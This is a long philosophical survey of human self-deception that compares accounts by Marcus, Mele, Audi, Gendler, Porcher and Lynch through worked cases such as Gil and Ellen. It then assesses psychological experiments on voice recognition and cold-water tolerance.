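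A person may know an action under one description and not under another. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. If he pumps to poison the people inside, he poisons them intentionally. But suppose he knows about the poison and says he didn't care and was only doing his job. By her test, that answer doesn't make the poisoning intentional. She then asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by what they say.

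*Action and Luminosity* (2018), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), points out that the claim also concerns what people are doing, not what they have done. A man can know that he is writing a letter without knowing whether he will finish it.

### Gil and the landscaper

Marcus's main example is Gil, who has bought a house with his wife Maya. The yard is large and overgrown, and neither of them is interested in gardening, so they hire a skilled landscaper called Johnny. Soon after Gil notices that Maya and Johnny have become friends, he declares it foolish to pay someone for a job he could do himself, and Johnny loses the job. Gil works slowly, exhausts and injures himself, and produces unattractive results, but he keeps going until he hears that Johnny now manages the garden centre at a local Home Depot. Then he admits defeat, and the couple hire someone else.

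Gil doesn't usually volunteer for errands, but he now often asks Maya whether she needs anything from Home Depot. He stops asking some months later, when Johnny moves to Miami. Maya accuses him of having kept her from seeing Johnny, and he vigorously denies it. He says that he had been looking for a hobby, and that she was the one who complained that he never helped with the shopping.

Marcus stipulates that Gil did these things in order to keep the two apart, and that he isn't lying when he denies it. The case brings three claims into conflict:

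1. Nobody can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it.
2. Self-deceptive action is intentional.
3. People who deceive themselves about doing something do not know that they are doing it.

Marcus holds that self-deceivers like Gil know what they are doing. It is also hard to deny that Gil kept Maya and Johnny apart intentionally, since that was the whole point of his landscaping. What people do unintentionally is usually an accidental by-product of something else, like the damage to the tulips.

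A follower of Anscombe could still say that she meant to explain only actions that people know in her special way, and that Gil's is not one of them. Marcus calls this "the shrugging strategy" and thinks it would backfire. Gil's landscaping serves his aim just as means serve ends in any intentional action. If it can do so without his knowing the aim, then knowledge begins to look inessential to ordinary action too, whereas Anscombe thinks it is part of what makes an action intentional.

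That argument won't persuade anyone who never accepted Anscombe's view, but Marcus has another, based on how people choose means. Someone who does one thing in order to achieve another has to see the first as a way of achieving the second. The first answers the question "How shall I do it?", which Marcus thinks arises only for people who already take themselves to be pursuing the end. That would explain why Gil drops the landscaping when Johnny changes jobs, takes up errands instead, and loses interest in them when Johnny leaves town. Marcus admits that this isn't a full defence of Anscombe's thesis. He doesn't compare his explanation with rival ones, and the argument supports the claim that Gil *believes* he is keeping them apart as much as the claim that he *knows* it.

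### An ability that pain masks

If Gil knows what he is doing, it is puzzling that he can't say so, since Anscombe describes practical knowledge as a kind of "being able to say". Marcus addresses this by distinguishing lacking an ability from being unable to exercise it. A man who can juggle six flaming torches can't do it while drunk, while somebody is shooting rubber bands at his face, or when a recent divorce has shaken his confidence. In each case he still has the ability, but something *masks* it, meaning that it temporarily keeps him from using it.

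Marcus thinks that Gil has the ability to say what he is doing, but that pain masks it. To say it, Gil would have to think about what he is doing, and the thought would show him that he is insecure about Maya and afraid that she will have an affair and leave him. This is so painful that he keeps the thought out of his mind. But people know many things they aren't thinking about, so he can still know what he is doing.

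The proposal resembles Fingarette's view that spelling out is a skill people can exercise or withhold. But Fingarette's self-deceiver withholds it for a reason, like a juggler who refuses to perform on his night off, and nothing masks his ability. Marcus's self-deceiver is more like the drunk, whose ability is masked. Marcus doesn't rule out that Gil pushes the painful thought away on purpose. If Gil does, then by Anscombe's thesis he must also know that he is doing that. Marcus accepts this, because Gil could know it without having it in mind.

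Some critics might think that Gil must be conscious of the connection between his landscaping and keeping Maya from Johnny for it to guide him. Marcus replies that Gil could be conscious of it and still miss his own aim. He imagines someone playing loud music because only the vibrations will shake a bomb off the bathroom sink and into a tub of water. This person knows that the noise annoys the neighbours but isn't trying to annoy them. Similarly, Gil may realise that Maya no longer sees Johnny but think this is a side effect of his new hobby.

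The man who finishes his brother's sentences is harder to explain, because he denies that he is undermining his brother even by accident. Marcus supposes that the man once finished a sentence out of kindness, saw a look of humiliation on his brother's face and enjoyed it. He then kept doing it while telling himself that he was helping. He now relies on his idea of being helpful to know when to speak, so he doesn't have to keep thinking about the effect. This history is believable, but it commits Marcus to saying that the man once consciously connected finishing his brother's sentences with humiliating him.

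### Neither a lie nor honest

Marcus says that Gil's denial is neither a lie nor honest. Gil doesn't have the truth in mind and isn't setting out to mislead Maya, but he has the aim he denies and knows that he has it. So his report is sincere, but an honest report also requires that the speaker not disavow what they know.

This category needs a slightly narrower definition of lying than the usual one. If knowing something includes believing it, Gil is telling Maya something he believes is false and wants her to accept, so he seems to be lying. Marcus allows that Gil may also believe the opposite, that he isn't keeping them apart, as long as he doesn't have both beliefs in mind. So we have to add to the definition that liars have in mind that what they say is false, which seems reasonable.

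A more serious difficulty arises if Maya confronts Gil while Johnny still works at Home Depot. Denying the charge would then help keep Maya and Johnny apart, because if she believed it, she might start doing the shopping herself. Perhaps Gil denies it for that reason. By Marcus's own reasoning, he could then intend to mislead Maya without having the intention in mind, and his denial wouldn't be sincere. Marcus could answer that the denial comes from pain and isn't part of the plan. This is plausible if Gil blurts it out once, but less so if he has a fresh excuse every weekend. Gil's denial is clearly sincere only if he isn't also using it to get what he wants.

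Marcus contrasts Gil with someone who has an implicit bias, one that influences his judgements without his endorsing it. A member of a search committee gives low marks to women who apply for a job in logic. If someone accuses him of trying to keep women out, he can honestly deny it, because that isn't his aim, even though his marks might suggest otherwise. When a colleague shows him the pattern, he learns something about himself, whereas Gil would only be admitting what he already knew.

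The distinction makes sense, but an observer may find it hard to apply, since both men's conduct tends to produce a result they say they don't want. The observer could learn more from what the committee member does when his usual method stops working. Suppose the department removes the names from the applications. If he is merely biased, his marks should become fairer. If he instead proposes a new requirement that hardly any of the women meet, and another when that one fails, he is behaving much more like Gil.

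### "I knew all along"

People who stop deceiving themselves often feel that they are both discovering something and recognising it. Marcus says they discover that they already knew. If Gil finally admits that he was keeping Maya from Johnny, he is simply saying what he was up to, which pain had prevented him from doing before. Marcus thinks this is why we want Gil himself to confirm our suspicion. We aren't asking him to agree that the evidence points that way, as we might ask a neighbour who had watched him struggling with the vines.

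But Gil might be reconstructing his past. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others*, argues that people have no direct access to their own beliefs, intentions and other attitudes. They infer them from sensory evidence, such as inner speech, using the same mental faculty they use to understand other people. If this is right, Gil could infer from the landscaping and the errands, as Maya did, that he must have been jealous, and mistake this conclusion for a memory. It would feel like recognition because it fitted the evidence so well.

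Gil's feeling of having known all along is therefore weak evidence that he did. The evidence would be stronger if he could add something that Maya hadn't already told him. He might remember the relief he felt in the car when he heard about Miami, or an evening when he almost told her and then went to look for his gloves. Such memories can be false too, but he would be less likely to have built them out of her accusation. If Gil had denied everything for years and gave in only after Maya had gone through the evidence with him several times, his claim that he had always known would count for very little.

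Shaw (2024), in *Marcus on self-conscious knowledge of belief*, raises a different objection, to Marcus's further claim that people always know what they believe. Shaw argues that although we sometimes say self-deceivers knew the truth all along "on some level", we wouldn't say they knew all along that they knew it, because that would suggest they already had the self-awareness that ends self-deception. Marcus (2024), in *Replies to Leite, Shaw, and Campbell*, answers that people can know something without having it in mind, whether it concerns the weather or their own beliefs. He also appeals to self-deceptive action, which he thinks we can't understand unless people know the aims they are hiding from themselves.

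Marcus's case for saying that Gil knew could survive even if Gil's later confession were pure reconstruction, because it rests on how Gil pursued his aim. However, Marcus also uses people's reactions when a belief comes to light to separate repressed beliefs from implicit bias. Leite (2024), in *Some challenges raised by unconscious belief*, contrasts a patient who says they never recognised a belief until now with one who says they always kind of knew. In reply, Marcus classes the belief that comes as a revelation with implicit bias, and the one that comes as no surprise with repression. If people can reconstruct having known, their reactions aren't a reliable way to tell the two apart.

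### When an ability is masked and when it is lost

Gil's silence would look the same if he had lost the ability to say what he was doing, or had never had it. Leite raises a similar worry about people who need a therapist's help to recognise what they believe. A bright student could pass the logic final after taking the course, but that doesn't mean the student is able to pass it now. Marcus compares these people to a surgeon, who remains able to operate when there are no instruments or assistants at hand. He thinks the surgeon is the better comparison because people repress only what they were once aware of. Therapy restores an awareness they once had, whereas the student still has to learn logic.

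This shows at most that they once had the ability. A woman who spoke fluent Portuguese at six may be unable to order coffee in it at forty, and we can't tell from her past fluency whether she has lost the language or is only nervous. A more useful question is what she would need to speak it again. If she only needs to calm down, nerves were masking her ability, but if she needs lessons, she had lost it.

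Ideally, Gil's case would work the same way. Suppose Maya convinces him that she isn't going to leave, and the next morning he tells her, unprompted, why he took over the yard. It would then be reasonable to think that fear had masked his ability. If he feels perfectly secure but still has no idea why until she lays out the dates, he probably didn't have the ability. In practice, people often get reassurance and evidence in the same conversation, so it may be impossible to tell which made the difference. It is also unclear whether Gil was ever aware of his aim. Marcus describes a moment when the man who finishes sentences saw what he was doing, but he doesn't describe one for Gil.

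Marcus allows that people can keep an ability they can't use in any circumstances that would normally call for it. A glass can be fragile, he says, even if God would hold it together whenever anyone dropped it. That may be true, but we know the glass is fragile because we know what it is made of and have seen other glasses break. Shaw asks what the point is of attributing suppressed self-knowledge to people if they need never show any sign of it. Marcus thinks this requires mental states to show too much in behaviour. Shaw's demand seems fair if nothing else supports the attribution, but it matters less in Gil's case because he shows plenty of signs.

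On Marcus's account, pain also interferes with oddly little. In *Precis of Belief, Inference, and the Self-Conscious Mind*, he describes a father whose money keeps disappearing from his wallet, but who doesn't conclude that his son is stealing again because the thought is too painful to consider. Yet when Gil hears about Johnny's new job, he works out that he should take over the shopping. Marcus can say that the father has failed to reach a belief, while Gil already has an aim and is working towards it. But then the pain has to stop Gil from talking about his aim while leaving his planning undisturbed. Drunkenness usually has broader effects, since a man too drunk to juggle will probably drop his keys as well. Fingarette has less trouble here, because a person who refuses to admit something has no reason to stop acting on it.

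### What a deflationary account could answer

People who deceive themselves about the world often start out not knowing the truth. Ellen hasn't seen her grades, so a deflationary account only has to explain why she believes they are good. But Gil, like the woman with the ladder, doesn't normally need evidence to know what he is doing. If he doesn't know that he is keeping Maya from Johnny, Mele has to explain why Gil lacks knowledge that people usually have just by acting.

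A suspicion also explains less about Gil than it does about Ellen. It could be enough to keep her from opening an email, but merely suspecting that he is trying to keep Maya from Johnny gives Gil no reason to drive to Home Depot. He goes because he wants to keep them apart. Marcus describes a man who is persuading his wife that she is insane and who changes his tactics as she responds. Marcus finds it untenable that this man is no more aware of his aim than he would be if her confusion were an accident.

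Mele has an independent reason to reject Anscombe's thesis that people must know what they are intentionally doing. Davidson challenged it with the example of a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. If the man succeeds, he makes them intentionally, but he may not know as he writes that the tenth copy is coming out. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, reports that philosophers have almost universally rejected the thesis because of this example, though he defends Anscombe's account. The example helps Mele less with Gil, because Davidson says that the man knows he is *trying* to make ten copies, while Gil denies that he was even trying to keep Maya from Johnny.

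In *Intentional Action Without Knowledge*, Vekony, Mele and Rose also tested what people without philosophical training think, by asking 250 American adults about skilled actions. In one story, Andy, who makes 92% of his free throws, takes a shot just as lightning cuts the power. He can't see or hear whether the ball goes in, but it does. Across the five stories, participants' agreement that the person had acted intentionally averaged 5.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, while their agreement that the person knew what they were doing averaged only 2.38.

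Andy is like Davidson's man, since he knows that he is trying to score. A second study of another 250 people is closer to what Mele needs, because it concerns habits. In one story, Suzy is so preoccupied with her day that she locks her front door without being aware of it and has to walk back from her car to check. Across the five stories about habits, agreement averaged 4.88 for acting intentionally and 3.32 for knowing. But participants read that Suzy was "completely unaware" of locking the door, which may have led them to deny that she knew. If a neighbour had asked what she was doing as she turned the key, she would presumably have said that she was locking up. None of the stories involves self-deception, and Vekony and colleagues don't claim that majority opinion can settle the question.

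Mele's best answer may be that an aim can guide people who have no beliefs about it. Gil wants Maya not to see Johnny, and he believes that she won't see him if he does the shopping himself. That desire and belief could together be enough to send him to the store. A cat stalking a bird changes course when the bird hops behind a bush, and nobody supposes that the cat must know it is stalking. Gil's plans are far more complicated, but they are clearer evidence that he keeps track of Johnny's job and Maya's errands than that he has any view about what he himself is doing.

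Marcus would say that this leaves out what is special about human action. Adults act for reasons, and Gil can't treat keeping Maya from Johnny as a reason to go shopping unless he understands it as his aim. The cat example makes it harder to infer that understanding from how well Gil adjusts his means. But unlike the cat, Gil talks to himself about why he does things and can usually explain them when asked, so it would be surprising if he had no idea of an aim he had pursued for months. Marcus has the stronger argument if Gil ever catches himself planning around Johnny, but Mele's explanation remains possible if he never does.

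Marcus suspects that deflationary accounts are wrong about self-deception more widely, and suggests that people may also know they have the beliefs and feelings they deny. In the 2019 paper he admits that he offers no argument for extending his view this far. Even if he is right about Gil, one could accept that Ellen knows what she is doing when she avoids her teacher, and still think she only suspects that she is failing.

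## Sincere denial without belief

If Ellen knows that she is failing biology and also believes that she is doing well, the static paradox returns. Some philosophers avoid the paradox by denying that she fully believes she is doing well. Robert Audi thinks she only has a tendency to affirm it. Tamar Gendler thinks she pretends it is true. José Eduardo Porcher, who follows Eric Schwitzgebel, thinks there is no fact about which of the two things she believes.

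A choice about money makes these views easier to compare. Suppose Ellen's aunt offers her either $100 now or $200 at the end of term if she passes biology. If Ellen cares only about the money, she should wait when she thinks she has a better than even chance of passing, because at even odds both offers are worth $100. She can choose without opening the email or looking at her results, so her fear of looking needn't affect her choice.

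### Affirming without believing

On Audi's view, as Mele summarises it, people who deceive themselves about *p* don't believe *p*. They unconsciously believe the truth but sincerely affirm *p*. Porcher (2014) explains in *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* that by sincere affirmation Audi means a tendency to endorse something in words, privately or publicly, so it counts if Ellen silently reassures herself on the bus. In a commentary on Mele's *Real self-deception*, Audi says that sincerely affirming something is a main element in believing it but doesn't guarantee belief. He is tempted to call the result "virtual belief".

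Another commentary on Mele's article, by Kent Bach, helps explain how someone could sincerely say what they don't believe. Bach points out that people who believe something usually think of it when the subject comes up. Someone who believes that Frankfort is the capital of Kentucky will usually think of Frankfort when asked for the capital. People also rely on beliefs that don't come to mind. Someone who believes that they never leave their glasses in the refrigerator won't look for them there, even if they never think about the refrigerator. Bach thinks self-deceivers resist thinking what they believe by explaining away the evidence, turning their attention elsewhere or filling their minds with more agreeable thoughts. He thinks they may still act on the belief.

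Ellen could avoid her teacher because she believes she is failing biology, while her only thoughts about the subject are that she missed nothing and that the teacher fusses. When she tells a friend she is doing well, she is saying what comes to mind and isn't trying to mislead anyone. Bach and Mele, unlike Audi, think self-deceivers needn't have the unwelcome belief at all.

If Audi is right, Ellen's confidence should show mostly in what she says. Her belief that she is failing should explain her dread, her avoidance of the teacher and most of her other choices. We should expect her to take the $100, probably with an excuse about a phone bill, because taking it without an excuse would come close to admitting why she wanted it.

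Porcher objects that Audi can explain only what self-deceivers say, although they often act on it too, sometimes with dire consequences. The woman who borrows money for her failing business is an example. Audi could answer that she isn't deceiving herself but has simply come to believe something false. He distinguishes self-deception from what he calls self-caused deception. In one of his examples, a man wants to believe that a plane crashed because of a mechanical failure, so he looks for people who think so. Instead, he happens to meet Eva, who convinces him that it was a bomb. The cause was in fact a mechanical failure, and his evidence as a whole supported that. Audi says that the man meets Mele's original four conditions but is only mistaken, because no part of him disagrees with what he says.

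The example shows that a biased search can end in an ordinary mistake, but not that the businesswoman has made one. Her hopes shaped her conclusion, whereas the man hadn't hoped for his. Audi's view therefore fits Ellen better than it fits people who risk something on what they say.

### Two meanings of "avow"

Audi uses "avowal" for sincere affirmation, while Fingarette uses it for accepting an engagement as one's own. Ellen avows, in Audi's sense, that she is doing well, but her trouble is that she won't avow, in Fingarette's sense, her struggle with the course.

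People can affirm, in Audi's sense, a proposition about anything, such as a spouse's fidelity or the cause of a plane crash. Fingarette is concerned only with what people themselves are doing or living through, and a person can affirm a truth about this without accepting it as their own. Suppose Paul's wife lists every slight he has inflicted on his sister, and he says, "I suppose I must be jealous." He may mean it and still treat his jealousy as a curious fact about himself that calls for no apology. Conversely, Ellen could accept her struggle without saying anything about it, by finding a tutor and rearranging her week around the lessons.

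The difference also affects what would end the self-deception. If Ellen sincerely said "I'm failing" and stopped saying otherwise, the conflict that Audi describes would be over. On Fingarette's account, she would also have to begin treating the failure as hers to deal with.

### Pretending without knowing it

Gendler (2007) proposes in *Self-Deception as Pretense* that, in paradigm cases, self-deceivers pretend that the welcome claim is true, in the sense of imagining or making believe that it is. Often they believe the unwelcome truth and don't believe the welcome claim. But the pretence is vivid, and it guides their actions in a wide range of circumstances much as a belief would.

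Gendler can explain why self-deceivers are sincere, which was hard to do with Bruce's version of pretence. In a footnote that Doggett quotes in *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*, she says that self-deceivers who reflect on their state "without inquiring too deeply" will probably think they believe the welcome claim. Their imagining does what a belief would normally do, so they mistake it for one. Like Funkhouser's self-deceivers, they are wrong about what they believe.

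Doggett adds that pretence would explain why people often start by deceiving others and end up deceiving themselves. Ellen might at first put on a cheerful voice about biology when her parents call on Sundays. After two months, the cheerful version could be what she thinks of whenever anyone mentions the subject.

On Gendler's view, we should expect Ellen to do more than talk confidently. She might send for brochures from medical schools or offer to help a classmate revise. She would be calm as long as nothing disturbed the pretence, and feel dread when the teacher approached. The pretence might lead her to wait for the $200. If her aunt instead offered $10,000 now or $20,000 later, her belief that she is failing would be more likely to guide her choice. But "a wide range of circumstances" is vague, and unless Gendler can say when pretence stops guiding people, she could explain either choice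 afterwards.

Her argument against calling the self-deceiver's attitude a belief begins with a claim by the philosopher David Velleman. As Porcher sets it out, it has three steps:

1. A mental state is a belief only if it aims at the truth.
2. Self-deception does not aim at the truth.
3. Therefore, the state that self-deception produces is not a belief.

Porcher replies that Gendler has confused a belief with the process that leads to it. A belief can aim at the truth and miss because a wish interfered while the person was forming it. Velleman himself allows that people can deceive themselves into holding false beliefs. Gendler's argument would also rule out far too many beliefs. Mele cites a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Some were presumably flattering themselves, but it would be strange to conclude that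 they didn't believe they were better.

Gendler could give up this argument and still be right about Ellen, but she would have to show that pretence can produce the same behaviour as belief. Porcher doubts that it can. If he imagines that he has won the lottery, he may look at expensive apartments online to prolong the daydream, but if he believes it, he may put down a deposit and quit his job. Following Van Leeuwen, he argues that people who act on something they imagine also rely on beliefs about their real situation, as the daydreamer does in knowing that he is only looking. This objection is strong if Ellen turns down free tutoring because she thinks she doesn't need it, but it matters much less if she only sends for brochures.

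Doggett questions whether pretence explains what is irrational about self-deception. He compares Alan, who insists that his worthless papers are great and pesters Oxford University Press to publish a collection of them, with Bob, a six-year-old who spends all day pretending to be a troll. Each imagines something vividly and acts on it while believing the opposite, but only Alan is irrational. Doggett considers the natural answer that Bob knows he doesn't believe he is a troll, whereas Alan thinks he believes his papers are great. That seems right, but it makes Alan's irrationality depend on his mistake about his own mind, and the pretence only explains how he came to make that mistake.

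Doggett also asks whether Gendler should replace pretence with what she calls *alief*, a habitual reaction that combines a representation of something, a feeling and a readiness to act. Gendler illustrates it with a study by Paul Rozin, in which people put what they knew was sugar into two containers. They labelled one "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and were reluctant to eat from the second. On Doggett's suggestion, Alan would have an alief that his work is great. Alief doesn't fit Ellen's denial, which she backs up with reasons and excuses. The way her stomach turns over when she sees the email is much more like the reaction to the sugar. If her reaction is an alief, it is weaker evidence that she believes she is failing, since people in Rozin's study didn't need to believe the sugar was poison to be reluctant to eat it.

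### No fact about what she believes

Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions to speak, act, feel and reason in certain ways. When someone has only some of them, it may be wrong to say either that they believe it or that they don't. He calls this an *in-between* state of belief. Similarly, if a man never loses his temper with his children but shouts at other drivers, it can be unclear whether he is patient, and learning more about him might not give us a yes or no answer.

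Porcher (2012) applies the idea to self-deception in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*. He argues by elimination, taking in turn the attitudes that Mele might ascribe to Dr Androvna, who denies her cancer but writes farewell letters:

1. She believes that she is well and also believes that there is a significant chance that she isn't. Porcher cites Paul Noordhof's doubt that the first belief would survive for long alongside the second, and adds that two separate beliefs of this kind would bring back a version of the static paradox.
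2. She has a single belief that she is well, and her confidence in it moves between 0.5 and 1. This never falls low enough to explain the letters.
3. Her confidence moves all the way between 0 and 1. This fits everything she does, but Porcher thinks it predicts nothing, because we would be changing our description to suit each new piece of behaviour.

He concludes that we should stop asking what Androvna really believes and describe her dispositions in as much detail as we can.

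Porcher's argument is strongest against the second option. It is weaker against the first, because the beliefs involved are no more contradictory than those of Mele's insured traveller. Porcher also dismisses the third option too quickly. If Chan and Rowbottom are right about why a person's confidence rises and falls, that option does predict that Androvna will write her letters soon after bad news and deny her illness once she has found some comfort.

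Porcher's view may still be right about Ellen. She is disposed to say she is doing well and to feel calm as she says it, but also to dread the email and to run from her teacher. She might wait for the $200 if her friends are listening and take the $100 if she is alone. On his view, neither choice has to reveal a hidden belief.

A list of dispositions doesn't explain why Ellen has this particular mixture. Porcher allows for a further account of how people acquire such mixtures, which could come from Mele, who would cite a biased treatment of evidence, or from Fingarette, who would cite a refusal. Porcher is therefore mainly warning against insisting on a yes or no about belief, rather than offering a rival to their views. An odd consequence for self-report is that if Ellen says "I believe I'm doing well", she claims something more definite than the facts support, but nobody can correct her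 by telling her what she believes instead.

### Deceived or escaping

Mele and Lynch argue, against Audi and Gendler, that people who know the truth and merely affirm or pretend otherwise aren't deceived. *On the "Tension" Inherent in Self-Deception* (Lynch 2012) distinguishes two kinds of people who have been described as in tension. Some have doubts about what they say, which Lynch regards as typical of self-deception. Others know the truth and want to avoid it. He classes the second group as escapists, using Longeway's term, and so thinks a theory of self-deception doesn't have to explain them.

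Lynch modifies Mele's account to cover people with doubts, replacing belief with degrees of conviction. He points out that in Kunda's caffeine study, women who drank a lot of caffeine rated their conviction at about 3 on a six-point scale, while everyone else averaged about 3.5. When Liberman and Chaiken repeated the study with a nine-point scale, the averages were 5.6 and 6.72. Their wishes seem to have made these women somewhat less convinced, but didn't turn belief into disbelief. Lynch infers that self-deceivers may seldom fully convince themselves of what they want to be true.

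Lynch's own example is a woman whose confidence in the bad news is 5 out of 10, when impartial peers would put theirs at 9. Lynch would call her self-deceived, although she doesn't believe the good news. If Ellen were like this, she would see little reason to prefer either of her aunt's two offers. Her doubts would explain her dread, and when she told her friend that she was doing well, she would be claiming more confidence than she had.

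The objection about escapism has some force against Audi. If Ellen believes she is failing, it isn't obvious what she is deceived about. Gendler can answer that Ellen is deceived about her own mind, because she thinks she believes that she is doing well. Audi could say the same, but he would then be explaining her deception partly by a mistaken belief about herself, and not only by her tendency to affirm that she is doing well.

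A further reply comes from Mele's own argument against modelling self-deception on lies. He compares self-deception with addiction. If addictions turned out not to be diseases, there would still be addicts, because we use the word "addiction" for whatever explains a certain kind of behaviour. He says self-deception is an explanatory concept too, so we shouldn't assume it has the same structure as deceiving someone else. But then, to exclude Audi's Ellen, he has to show that a false belief explains her conduct better, not merely that the word "deceived" suggests one.

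Calling her an escapist also leaves her denial unexplained. Suppose a man owes a lot of tax and watches films all weekend to keep his mind off it. If his wife asks whether he owes the money, he says yes. When Ellen's friend asks about biology, Ellen says it is going well. She may have the same motive as the man, but he admits the truth when asked, and we still have to explain how she can sincerely deny it, whatever we call her.

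Mele has a better objection, which is to ask why we should think Ellen doesn't believe what she sincerely says, at least to some degree. Bach's description offers one answer, that she is only saying what comes to mind. Her choices would help to decide whether she believes it. If she kept taking the $100 in private, at odds that would make this foolish for anyone even modestly confident of passing, it would be hard to say she had much belief that she was doing well.

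The table compares the main accounts. It applies them to Ellen, except for Marcus's, which concerns Gil.

| Account | Is the truth known? | Is the falsehood believed? | What is wrong with the report? | What would count against the account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | She believes it, behind a boundary | Yes | She reports one belief and denies the other | She compares the two beliefs directly and keeps both |
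| Mele | No, though she may suspect it | Yes | It is false about her grades but true about her belief | She makes choices that a mere suspicion can't explain |
| Funkhouser and Fernández | She believes it | No, but she believes that she believes it | It is false about her grades and about her belief | She risks a lot on doing well |
| Fingarette | He avoids the question | He leaves this open | She won't accept her struggle as her own | She admits the truth as soon as someone draws her attention to it |
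| Marcus | Yes, Gil knows what he is doing | Possibly | It is sincere but not honest | Gil feels secure and still can't say what he was doing |
| Audi | She unconsciously knows or believes it | No | She affirms what she doesn't believe | She acts on the welcome claim in private and at a cost |
| Gendler | She often believes it | No, she pretends | She mistakes imagining for believing | She keeps acting on the welcome claim when the stakes are very high |
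| Schwitzgebel and Porcher | No definite answer | No definite answer | It claims a definite belief that she doesn't have | A single belief predicts nearly everything she says, does and feels |
| Lynch | No, she is unsure | Not fully | It overstates her confidence | She consistently acts as if certain that she is failing |

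## Experiments in which conduct and report come apart

The choices that would reveal Ellen's beliefs are imaginary, but psychologists have tried to produce real conflicts between what people say about themselves and what their bodies or conduct suggest. Mele ended his 1997 article with a challenge to readers who think that some self-deceivers hold both the true belief and the false one. He asked them for evidence of such a case, which he thought the experiments done by then had not supplied.

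A conflict between what a person does and what they report can have several causes. It is evidence of hidden knowledge only if it would be hard to explain without supposing that the person believed the truth. If a wish has changed what the person thinks, the person has a biased belief. To show disavowal, a psychologist would need evidence that the person could admit the truth and has a motive for refusing to.

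### Hearing one's own voice

Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon*, held that self-deceivers have two contradictory beliefs at the same time, are unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it. Because many people dislike the sound of their own recorded voice, they played recorded voices to 60 undergraduates and asked whose they were. They also measured the students' skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Students who failed to recognise their own voice often showed the bodily reaction that normally goes with recognising it, and other measures suggested that they didn't know they had made a mistake.

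A second experiment, also with 60 undergraduates, tested for a motive. Gur and Sackeim arranged for some students to succeed at a task and others to fail, on the theory that people who have just failed would rather not be confronted with themselves. As they predicted, the students who had failed misidentified their own voices more often, and those who had succeeded misidentified other people's voices more often.

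Mele doubts that a skin response shows a belief. The body may react to a familiar voice before the person recognises it well enough to form even an unconscious belief about whose it is. A mother may be startled by a child's cry on a neighbour's television without believing at any level that her own child is in the next flat.

Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, supported this objection with experiments that produced almost exactly the same results using voices other than the listener's. Mele notes that these were the voices of acquaintances, so perhaps the students in the original experiment believed that the voice wasn't theirs and also registered that it was familiar, which would not be a contradiction. Gibbins and Douglas also offered other explanations of the evidence about motives, and argued that Gur and Sackeim still had to prove their case.

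In a commentary on Mele's article, Sackeim and Gur complained that he had made their theory impossible to test. They argued that if only what people say counts as evidence of belief, nobody could ever find a belief that people can't report, and that decades of research on lie detection had relied on bodily signs. But Mele can accept evidence other than speech. Suppose a student denied that a recording was hers, yet regularly chose it when the experimenter offered a prize for bringing back her own tape. Her choice would be much better evidence than sweating, because it would make sense only if she took the voice to be hers. The research on lie detection doesn't help Sackeim and Gur, since lie detectors measure arousal and the examiner has to infer its cause.

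The voice experiments show that people can react physically to something they sincerely fail to report. Mele and Fingarette can both accept this result, and it gives little support to either's account.

A recent experiment has the same weakness. *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* (Dolan, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Turin gave 32 volunteers logic puzzles, then random feedback on their performance. The feedback placed each volunteer definitely or probably among the best or the worst. All of them then had to convince a supposed expert in lie detection that they had scored among the best. Their skin conductance was highest when they were lying and lowest when they were telling the truth. When the feedback was uncertain, both their skin conductance and their confidence that they had convinced the expert fell in between.

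The researchers interpret the uncertain cases as self-deception. But the volunteers were following instructions, and people who have heard only that they probably did well or badly have good reason to be unsure. Their partial confidence can explain a moderate sweat response without any hidden belief. If anything, the result fits Lynch's view that self-deceivers often claim more confidence than they have, though 32 people are too few to support much.

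### Cold water and a healthy heart

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), Quattrone and Tversky asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it. According to Stanford University News Service, the students thought the experiment was about how sudden temperature changes affect the heart after exercise.

The researchers then told the students that people have one of two types of heart, and that the worse type means a shorter life. They told some students that tolerating more cold after exercise is a sign of the better type, and told others that tolerating less is. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, the students all put their arms back in the water. Most of them kept their arms in for longer or shorter than before, whichever they had been told was the sign of a better heart.

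Keeping an arm in cold water can't improve anyone's heart, so the students were producing only a sign of health. *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023) reports that when the researchers asked the students whether they had changed their times on purpose, 29 denied it and 9 admitted it. Many of the nine said the water had changed temperature. About 60% of those who denied trying thought they had the healthier heart, compared with 20% of those who admitted it.

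Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the students who denied trying believed they hadn't tried but also believed, unconsciously, that they had. Mele accepts that these students tried and that most of them were sincere in denying it. He rejects the hidden belief because it explains nothing. We can explain what the students did by supposing only that they wanted a healthy heart and thought a change in their tolerance would be a sign of one. He compares them to Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents to love her. She believes she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer, and has no belief, even an unconscious one, about her real reason.

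In Mele's view, the wish to be healthy led the students both to shift their tolerance and to believe that they weren't doing so. Quattrone and Tversky suggested how the false belief might arise. People generally think they can't control their pain threshold, so a student could reason that the change couldn't have been deliberate. Mele adds that the wish may have kept this thought in the student's mind while distracting them from signs of effort, such as how much their arm hurt.

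Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, think this explanation attributes too much to a wish. They argue that whatever made the students change their times must have registered both how long the students would naturally have held out and how long they did hold out. It manufactured evidence rather than just interpreting it in a biased way.

The students didn't need to register both how long they lasted and how long they would have lasted without the wish. A runner who hears her friends cheering can go faster without first working out how fast she would have gone in silence. Likewise, a student who hoped to last longer may have found the pain easier to bear, and one who hoped to give up sooner may have paid more attention to it.

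Marcus's argument about Gil is also weak here, because it depended on Gil repeatedly changing his methods, and the students used only one method, once. The wording of the question matters too. According to the Stanford account, most of the students denied making a *conscious* effort, and that denial could have been true.

The difference between those who admitted trying and those who didn't is interesting but unreliable, because only nine people admitted it. Twenty per cent of nine is about two people, so one or two different answers would have changed the result. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec take the nine to be people who tried to deceive themselves and failed. They may be right, but people who already felt pessimistic about their hearts may also have been more willing to admit cheating.

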